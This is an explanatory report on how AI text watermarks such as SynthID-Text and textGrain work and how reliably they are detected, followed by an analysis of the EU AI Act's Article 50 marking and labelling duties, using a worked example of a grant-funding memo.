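Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The model might score "grey" and "overcast" about equally, and normally a random number determines which one it picks. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the last few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute the number and check whether the words in the text fit it.

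Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's version, the key and the preceding words give each candidate word $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the word a probability of $p_v$, the software picks the word with the highest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and a number of 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and a number of 0.8. The values are about 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Different preceding words would give different numbers, and over many such choices the model would still write "grey" 60% of the time.

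To test a text of $n$ tokens, the detector looks up the number $R_t$ for each token that appears and computes

$$S=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln(1-R_t), \qquad z=\frac{S-n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 400 tokens score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. Marked text scores higher because tokens with high numbers are more likely to be chosen. The z-score is how many standard deviations a text's score is above the unmarked average. If the detector reports a mark whenever z exceeds 2.33, it wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts.

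In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues raise the probability of a random set of "green" words, which changes how often the model uses each word. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI instead chose methods that leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

None of these methods can add much of a watermark where one next token is far more likely than any other. After "2 + 2 =", for example, the next token is almost certainly "4", whatever the key.

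### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, Google's watermarking method for Gemini. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

The software first draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. It then runs a knockout tournament. In each round, it uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1, and a 1 beats a 0. It breaks ties at random.

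Suppose the four draws are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "grey". If "overcast" has a 1 in both rounds and "grey" has a 0 in both, "overcast" wins its first match and then the final. An obscure synonym like "nubilous" could hardly ever win, because it would almost never be drawn.

The detector computes the same 0s and 1s for the words in the text and averages them over all $n$ tokens and $m$ rounds:

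$$\bar g=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t).$$

Here $g_\ell(x_t)$ is the value of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$. The average for unmarked text is about 0.5. With 400 tokens and ten rounds, the average would exceed 0.518 in only about 1% of unmarked texts, so a small surplus of 1s is enough to detect the watermark.

### How textGrain limits the key's influence

In Aaronson's method, the key fully determines every token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. OpenAI's textGrain limits how much the key determines and leaves the rest to chance. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how textGrain picks each token.

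1. The key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers. The table has one row for each block and several columns.
2. For each column, the software raises the probability of blocks with high numbers and lowers the others. Averaged over the columns, every block keeps the probability the model gave it. A fixed budget limits how much of the model's uncertainty the key can remove.
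3. The software selects a column with the key, then draws a block and a word by chance, using that column's probabilities.

Suppose there are only two columns, and "grey" and "overcast" are in different blocks. The software might give "overcast" a probability of 60% in one column and 20% in the other. The average is still 40%, but knowing the column removes about 13% of the uncertainty about the word.

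The detector finds the table entry for each word's block in the selected column and converts it to a percentile $Y_t$ between 0 and 1. The statistic is then almost the same as Aaronson's:

$$T=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln(1-Y_t).$$

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain's mark is harder to find after heavy editing than Aaronson's. They consider long texts of $n$ tokens in which a share $n^{-p}$ of the tokens still carry the mark, and the model's uncertainty about each word shrinks as $n^{-q}$. A detector can find textGrain's mark if $p+q<1/2$, and Aaronson's if $2p+q<1$. If $q$ is 0.4, $p$ must be below 0.1 for textGrain and below 0.3 for Aaronson's method. In a text of 10,000 tokens, about 40% of the tokens would still have to carry the mark for textGrain, but only about 6% for Aaronson's method.

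These percentages illustrate the size of the gap but are not thresholds for real documents, because the proof ignores constant factors and applies as text length grows without limit. The gap disappears when the model has plenty of choice ($q=0$). Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the gap to the fixed number of columns, not to the randomness that textGrain preserves, so OpenAI could narrow it with more columns and a better detector.

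### Which text carries a mark, and who can check

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists marks for models as old as Claude Opus 3. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how often the model picks less likely words. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region.

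OpenAI limited its watermark by region. The company said on 5 October that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

| Product | Which text carries a mark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | All text from supported models worldwide, including through the API and cloud partners; users cannot turn it off | Organisations such as regulators, police, media, researchers and schools, plus some business customers, in a private preview |
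| ChatGPT and Codex | Text for eligible users in the EU, on all plans | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
| OpenAI's API | Text from some models, in any country, if the customer turns the mark on | The same approved organisations |
| Gemini | Text from Google's consumer products | Google has published the code, but it cannot find Gemini's mark without Google's key |

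The contractor who translated the passage for the funding memo could work in Lisbon or São Paulo. The English text would carry a watermark in either city if the contractor used Claude, but at most in Lisbon if they used ChatGPT. The official reading the memo doesn't know which tool the contractor used and may not know the city, and a grants office may not qualify to use either company's detector.

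Content Credentials on files are easier to check. Anthropic offers a free public tool that reads the ones Claude attaches to images, and OpenAI has public tools for images and audio.

### How often detectors find the mark

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to vary the wording.

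The nearest public evidence about Claude's mark comes from tests of the open-source version of SynthID-Text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested it on answers to 500 open-ended questions from two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers detected the mark much less often than OpenAI detected its own. On code, detection was barely better than chance, and at least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the mark.

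*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from the same method with a different model, even with only one false positive allowed in 1,000.

| Test | False positive rate | Found at 200 tokens | Found at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of textGrain on psychology text | 1% | About 80% | About 95% |
| Nemecek and colleagues' test of SynthID-Text | 1% | 39% | 56–59% |
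| *TextSeal2*'s test of SynthID-Text | 0.1% | 89% | – |
| *TextSeal2*'s test of a textGrain copy | 0.1% | 89% | – |

The tests differed in the model, the sampling settings and the strength of the mark, and these differences evidently matter more than which method is used. *TextSeal2* comes from a team at Meta that was promoting its own watermark and had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's description because the code was not public.

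Speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models, can also weaken the watermark. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one accepts or replaces them. When the Meta team turned this on, detection of SynthID-Text fell from 89% to 50%. Detection of the textGrain copy fell to 67%, or to 84% with OpenAI's procedure, which made generation slightly less efficient. The detection rate for Claude or ChatGPT therefore depends partly on engineering choices that users can't see.

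Scattered edits weaken a watermark disproportionately because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. In Meta's tests, the key used the previous three tokens, so changing one token can alter its own score and those of the next three. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 32% ($0.75^4$) keep their original scores.

Suppose marked 400-token passages have an average z-score of 4, with a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of them exceed 2.33, as in OpenAI's psychology test. After the edits, the average falls to about 1.3, and about 14% still exceed 2.33. This rough estimate is close to the 17% that Rijo reports for OpenAI's detector after changes to 25% of the words. If the replaced words instead formed one block at the end of the passage, the average would be about 3 and the detector would still find the mark in 75% of cases.

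Ordinary office work can produce scattered edits on this scale. Axon's Draft One has a setting that requires officers to change at least 10% to 40% of the words. If the model behind Draft One watermarked its text, those edits could also make the model's involvement harder to detect.

### Finding the contractor's passage in the memo

The contractor's passage makes up 400 of the memo's 4,000 tokens. Suppose it scores z = 4 when tested alone. Unmarked text would score that high only about 3 times in 100,000. If the detector tests the whole memo and nothing else in it carries this mark, the other 3,600 tokens add random variation but no signal. The marked share is now 0.1 and the text is ten times as long, so the score becomes

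$$z=4\times 0.1\times\sqrt{10}\approx 1.3.$$

This is below the 1% threshold of 2.33, so the detector would report no mark even though one passage is strongly marked.

The detector could instead test ten separate windows of 400 tokens. If the passage exactly fills one of them, that window scores 4 again. With a 1% false positive rate per window, though, an unmarked memo has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to about 3.1 brings the overall risk back to 1%, and a score of 4 is still high enough to detect the passage. But if half the passage is in one window and half in the next, each window scores only 2, and the detector misses it.

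TextSeal, an earlier watermark from Meta, has a more flexible search. Its detector tests windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, moving each window by half its length at a time (Sander, Chang and colleagues, *TextSeal*, 2026). It also tests the whole text and combinations of separate windows, then corrects the result for the number of places searched.

They tested this by inserting a 400-token marked answer into unmarked Wikipedia text. A test of the whole text no longer detected the mark at the 1% significance level once the text exceeded about 4,000 tokens, the length of the memo. The window search still found it in a 12,000-token text, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. When they split the answer into equal fragments within an 8,000-token text, the search worked with up to three fragments but did worse with five, because each then had only about 80 tokens.

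This search might still miss the contractor's passage. A 4,000-token memo has about 320 windows, and 320 tests, each with a 3 in 100,000 risk of a false positive, carry a combined risk of about 1%. TextSeal multiplies this by three because it tries three kinds of test, so the corrected risk is about 3% and the passage narrowly misses the 1% threshold. The inserted answers must have had stronger marks than the contractor's passage, because Sander and colleagues had chosen settings that gave the model more freedom in its choice of words.

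If the official knew where the contractor's passage began and ended, they could test only that passage, without these corrections. Either the contractor's original email or a manifest that marked the paragraph as a separate region would be enough to identify it. Even a simple record of who supplied which paragraph would make the watermark much more useful.

### Writer, translator or proofreader

Anthropic says that its mark can show only that Claude was likely involved at some point. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation carries a mark because Claude chooses every word, while light proofreading may change too few words to leave a detectable mark.

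These rules could easily lead the official to check the wrong part of the memo. If the contractor used Claude, the carefully checked translation would have a strong mark. The unchecked interview summary might have an equally strong one, or none if the meeting tool used a model that doesn't mark its text. The analyst's own text might have no detectable mark, even if the word processor's assistant had changed an important figure.

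The score also does not show how much of a document came from a model. If the whole memo scored 4, about a third of it might have a mark as strong as the one in the contractor's passage, or all of it might have a mark about a third as strong. The weaker mark could occur if the text was technical and left the model little choice of words.

OpenAI's detector does not identify the user or reveal the prompt or conversation. This protects the contractor's privacy, but the official can't learn from it whether the contractor asked for a faithful translation or a persuasive passage about local conditions.

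A negative result is even less informative than a positive one. The passage may be too short or too heavily edited for a detector to find a watermark, or it may come from a model that doesn't watermark its output or uses another company's key. Anthropic warns that its detector cannot confirm that a person wrote a text.

A watermark would also have done little to expose the invented references in Deloitte's report to the Australian government. Citations are short and follow a fixed format, so they leave the model few word choices that could carry a watermark.

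### When a second company's model rewrites the text

Suppose the contractor translates the passage with Claude and the analyst then pastes it into ChatGPT in the EU. If the analyst asks only for a spelling check, most of Claude's words and most of its watermark remain. ChatGPT's few corrections probably add no detectable watermark.

If the analyst asks for a complete rewrite, ChatGPT generates new wording with OpenAI's watermark. In Meta's tests, paraphrasing by a language model removed almost every watermark, so Anthropic's detector would probably find nothing, while OpenAI's might detect its own watermark. In that case, the official would learn that ChatGPT rewrote the text but not that Claude translated it.

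A partial rewrite could leave traces of both marks, each too weak to detect. Even if both detectors found a mark, the official would not know which model had worked on the passage first, or whether they had worked on different sentences.

Each company uses its own keys. Nemecek and colleagues note that the companies have no shared detection service, and consider it an open question how to check text that has passed through several companies' models. An official could send a passage to every company, but four independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together wrongly flag about 4% of human-written passages.

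A shared service could let the official check several companies' marks at once, but it could not recover a mark that a rewrite had removed. A chain of signed records would preserve both steps if both services issued records and people passed them on.

### Criticism and the companies' replies

Thousands of people discussed Anthropic's announcement online, many of them worried about quality, and the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. The available tests give little support to the concern about quality. Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text changed the prose of their two models no more than a different random seed did. On programming problems, the watermark made no measurable difference to Gemma's success rate, while Llama's fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

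Sander, Chang and colleagues also asked people to compare 6,000 pairs of answers with and without TextSeal's mark. About 79% of the comparisons were ties, and the rest split almost evenly. Anthropic says its own tests of Claude's mark found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, because Anthropic has not released matched answers with and without the mark.

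False accusations are a more serious concern. If a school checks 10,000 human-written essays at a false positive rate of 1%, it will wrongly flag about 100. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough for education. The school could raise the threshold from 2.33 to 4, which would reduce the expected number of false flags to less than one. But for passages with an average score of 4, this would reduce the detection rate from about 95% to 50%. A school that wants to avoid accusing innocent students should accept the lower detection rate.

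OpenAI kept its detector off the public web at launch because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". This prevents casual accusations, but also stops accused people from running the test themselves. Anthropic plans to expand access to its detector over time.

Nemecek and colleagues object that the company that makes the detector also sets its threshold, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results. They want companies to publish error rates, give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and let people challenge a result without relying on the company alone. These demands are reasonable. A score would let the accused student's teacher distinguish a borderline 2.4 from a much more convincing 6, and publishing error rates would not reveal the key.

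A company could also publish one key for a weaker public test and keep another secret. In *TextSeal2*'s experiments, a test using only the public key detected 27% of 100-token answers and 67% of 200-token answers. The Meta team did not study how people might exploit a public key, so this is not yet a complete solution.

Critics also fear that the mark could identify users. Anthropic says it contains no information about a person, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could secretly give each customer a different key and then identify the customer by checking which key matches. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an independent audit of the keys could rule it out.

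Watermarks may also be unfair to people writing in a second language. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI had raised this concern about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. Some style-based detectors wrongly flag such writers more often because simple vocabulary is predictable to a model. Nemecek and colleagues say this finding does not directly apply to watermark detectors, which look for a key instead. They also note that no company has published detection rates for different languages or groups of users.

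Even a detector that makes no errors could cause unfair treatment. Someone who writes in Portuguese and has a model translate every document will be correctly flagged far more often than a native English speaker with the same ideas. Anthropic replies that a mark doesn't show who wrote the text, but schools can apply to use its detector, and a teacher may not read the explanation. If the official gets a positive result for the contractor's passage, the sensible next step is to ask for the Portuguese draft.

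## The EU's marking and labelling duties along the supply chain

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their text watermarks because of Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The article requires companies to mark what their AI systems generate. In a narrower set of cases, it also requires the organisations that use those systems to tell the audience that the content is AI-generated. It places almost no duties on the people in between, such as the contractor who emailed the translated passage for the funding memo.

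### What Article 50 requires

Under the Act, a provider supplies an AI system under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated.

Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose both deepfakes and AI-generated or manipulated text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deepfakes are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. People must be able to notice the disclosure without special software, so according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark alone.

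Both duties have large exceptions. Providers don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. Deployers don't have to label text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Neither duty applies to uses the law authorises for investigating crime, so an EU police force might not have to label a report from a tool like Draft One, whereas California's police-report law requires a notice.

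The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples of what does and doesn't count as standard editing. Correcting grammar, transcribing a conversation and translating a text count as minor changes. Summarising a text, or rewriting it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning, does not. The draft Guidelines had listed translation among the changes that require marking, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. The Guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

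The Guidelines also exclude source code and its comments, so a function that a coding agent writes for the grants software needs no mark. Providers only have to make it possible to find out that AI was involved, and do not have to "record or keep a full provenance chain".

### When the duties began

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, gave providers until 2 December to meet the marking duty for generative systems that were already on the market. Newer systems had to comply from the start, and deployers had to label their content from August.

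Nobody has to go back and mark older content. But if a model wrote a public report in July and the deployer published it in September, the deployer had to label it, unless the exception for reviewed text applied.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify a marking method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it is adequate. Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough.

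The Code usually requires two layers of marking, because no single method is reliable enough.

| Output | Marks that signatories must add |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file such as a Word document or PDF | Signed metadata, and a watermark unless the text is very short |
| Longer text without a file, such as a chatbot's answer | A watermark |
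| Text without a file, under 200 tokens | None |

The 200-token threshold reflects what current watermarks can do, and Bontcheva and colleagues expect it to fall. For now, someone could assemble a 4,000-token memo from 25 answers of 160 tokens each, and the Code wouldn't require a watermark in any of them. A company that marks all its text, as Anthropic does, might still leave a detectable pattern across the whole memo.

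Signatories must also provide a free detector. It must be open to the general public if the public may see the content, but companies may temporarily limit detectors for text watermarks to verified experts because the results can mislead. On request, the detector must issue a signed result with a hash of the content, the time and an identifier for the detector. An official with access could file this attestation with the memo, and anyone could later confirm what the detector had found and when.

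By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could run a shared service, for example, or add a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies the right detector. With either, the official would not have to send the contractor's passage to every AI company.

The rules against removing marks are weaker. Signatories must try to keep existing metadata marks when their AI systems process a file, and must forbid users from intentionally removing them. They also may not sell tools designed to defeat marks. But the duty to preserve marks covers only metadata, so a rewrite may still erase another company's watermark.

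By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Apple or xAI. A few public bodies have signed the deployer section, including the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania.

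### Who owes what for the memo

Suppose the agency is in an EU country and all the AI tools are on the EU market. On a plain reading of the Act and the Guidelines, the duties fall as follows.

| Who | What they did | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind the meeting tool's model | Supplied the model | None for supplying a model |
| Meeting tool's vendor | Transcribed and summarised the interview | Mark the summary, but not the transcript |
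| Translation service | Translated the passage | None |
| Contractor | Emailed the translation to the analyst | None |
| Image generator's company | Generated the chart | Mark the picture |
| Word processor's maker | Reworded the analyst's text | Mark substantial rewriting, but not light corrections |
| Agency | Used the memo internally | None for the text |
| Official | Read the memo and decided | None |

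The meeting tool's vendor can use the model company's watermark but is still responsible for making sure the output has one. If it uses OpenAI's API, for instance, it has to turn the watermark on. The vendor probably couldn't use the Guidelines' exemption for closed business systems, because that covers only strictly technical output, and output from an interview with a grant applicant isn't strictly technical.

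The word processor's maker has the hardest distinction to make. If the assistant fixes a comma, no mark is necessary, but if it cuts a caveat from the budget section, it has changed the meaning and a mark is needed. The software would have to tell these edits apart automatically, thousands of times a day, or mark everything, including text it has only lightly corrected.

Under the EU's labelling rules, the contractor can lawfully email the passage without mentioning the translation. The contractor is probably the deployer here, because a client that commissions work without controlling how the contractor uses AI is not a deployer. But deployers only have to disclose deepfakes and published text. The European Commission gives the example of a consultant who uses AI on advice for a client, and says the labelling duty does not apply.

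The agency doesn't have to tell the official either. Text counts as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, and internal documents don't qualify. Article 50(4) therefore wouldn't require anyone to disclose that a model had written an entire memo that determines who receives public money.

The rule for deepfakes has no such limit. If the colleague had generated a realistic photograph of the project site, the agency would have had to disclose that AI had generated it, even inside the building, although the Code allows a notice in the software or the room instead of on the picture. The law would not require a similar disclosure for an invented cost in the budget section. The bar chart probably isn't a deepfake, even if its bars are wrong, because it doesn't depict a real object or event.

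Article 26(11) separately requires deployers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to inform people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Even if this duty applied here, the agency would have to inform the applicant, not the official.

The official could still look for the hidden marks on the summary and the chart, if the marks survived. Article 50 does not require the agency to preserve the chart's metadata when it exports the memo to PDF. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass content on have no duty to preserve marks either, though the Commission strongly encourages them to.

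### If the agency publishes the memo

If the agency put the memo on its website, the labelling duty could apply, since public administration counts as a matter of public interest. The agency would then have to label the memo or have a person review it. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a check of the facts, so a spell-check or a quick approval isn't enough.

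By that standard, the contractor's comparison with the Portuguese original was a real review of the translation. The interview summary would probably fail, because nobody replayed the recording. The exception would also no longer apply if the analyst ran the assistant again after the final review and it made a substantive change.

This test is demanding as written, but the Code makes it hard for outsiders to verify that it has been met. Signatories without an existing editorial process must adopt a review policy and publish contact details for whoever is responsible, but they do not have to document each review. An inspector could find a good policy and a responsible person but no evidence that anyone had checked this memo. A signed review statement, like the one the contractor could add to the memo's chain of attestations, would provide that evidence.

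Labelling duties are harder to assign for consultants' reports like Deloitte's. A government department that only commissions a report isn't a deployer, and a consultant's private advice isn't published text. When the department later publishes the advice, it is not obvious which of them has to label it. Article 50 doesn't require the consultant to disclose its AI use on delivery, so the simplest solution is to require this in the contract.

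### California's and China's rules for platforms

California and China both place duties on platforms in the middle of the chain. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video, but not text. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detector and to include hidden information in their output about the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. This is more than the EU requires, since the Code only encourages companies to name the system.

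The law also applies when one company licenses the system to another. The provider must require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled it.

California amended the law in 2025 to add duties for large social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines. From January 2027, they must check content for provenance data in a widely adopted format, tell users when the data indicates AI generation, and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. Separate duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028. The platform duties address the loss of provenance data that journalists found when they uploaded marked files to social media, but the agency's email system and word processor would not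 count as large platforms.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also cover text. Providers must add a hidden label to a file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. If their output needs a visible label, any file that users download or export must also include that label.

Platforms in China must read a file's metadata when someone uploads it. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a visible notice. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that it is possibly generated. If the platform only detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected. The platform then adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. Of the three legal systems, only China's requires an intermediary to add to the record in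 this way.

Under the Chinese approach, copied paragraphs still lose their metadata, and users have to declare AI content only when they publish it through an online service, so the contractor could still email the passage without declaring it. The reference numbers could also make it easier to trace content to the person who made it, whereas the EU Guidelines advise providers not to process information about the creator for marking purposes.

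### Is a yes-or-no mark useful?

The Commission's case for marking is mainly about public debate. In a press release reposted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. A simple mark suits that purpose. Someone who sees a video of a politician taking a bribe needs to know quickly whether a model generated it. A company can also add marks to billions of files without knowing how people will use them.

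It is also about as much as a provider can honestly state. The company behind the image generator knows that its tool drew the chart, but can't know whether someone will later compare the bars with the budget. The Code's visible labels are similarly limited. Bontcheva and colleagues say they are meant to inform people about AI's role, not about whether the content is trustworthy.

Critics object that readers will treat a label as a warning anyway, and that it will stigmatise people who used AI for ordinary help. Meta's experience in 2024 supports this concern. It put the label "Made with AI" on real photographs that people had only retouched, then changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained.

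The EU's exceptions for editing and translation reduce this risk, but they also leave out information that a reader might want. A model chose every English word in the contractor's passage, yet the law exempts the passage from marking, as it would a corrected comma. Publishers also don't have to label AI text that someone has properly reviewed, so a compulsory label means both that AI was involved and that nobody took responsibility for checking the result. That would justify some suspicion of the labelled text. The absence of a label means much less, because the text could be human-written, reviewed, exempt or simply unlabelled.

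By the standards of WITNESS, a human-rights video organisation, the EU's rules protect people's identity well but are less good at showing how a piece of media was made. This is because the phrase "AI-generated or manipulated" covers everything from a fabricated riot to a real photograph with one object removed.

More detailed labels seem to help. In tests of the EU's optional icons in several member states, people found versions with a word such as "modified" clearer than the letters "AI" alone. The Code also encourages companies to record the kind of edit, and allows detectors to report where the changes are. A yes-or-no mark is a useful start for a political video, but for the memo, the official would learn more from two sentences in the analyst's covering email.

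### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

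No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December 2026. That isn't surprising, since the marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December. China had already targeted unlabelled content as part of a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025.

Providers will probably be easier to police than deployers. An inspector can check whether the meeting tool marks its summaries by generating a few and running the vendor's detector on them. But if a publisher leaves the label off an unreviewed article, the page looks the same as one that an editor checked, and the publisher may have no record of any review.
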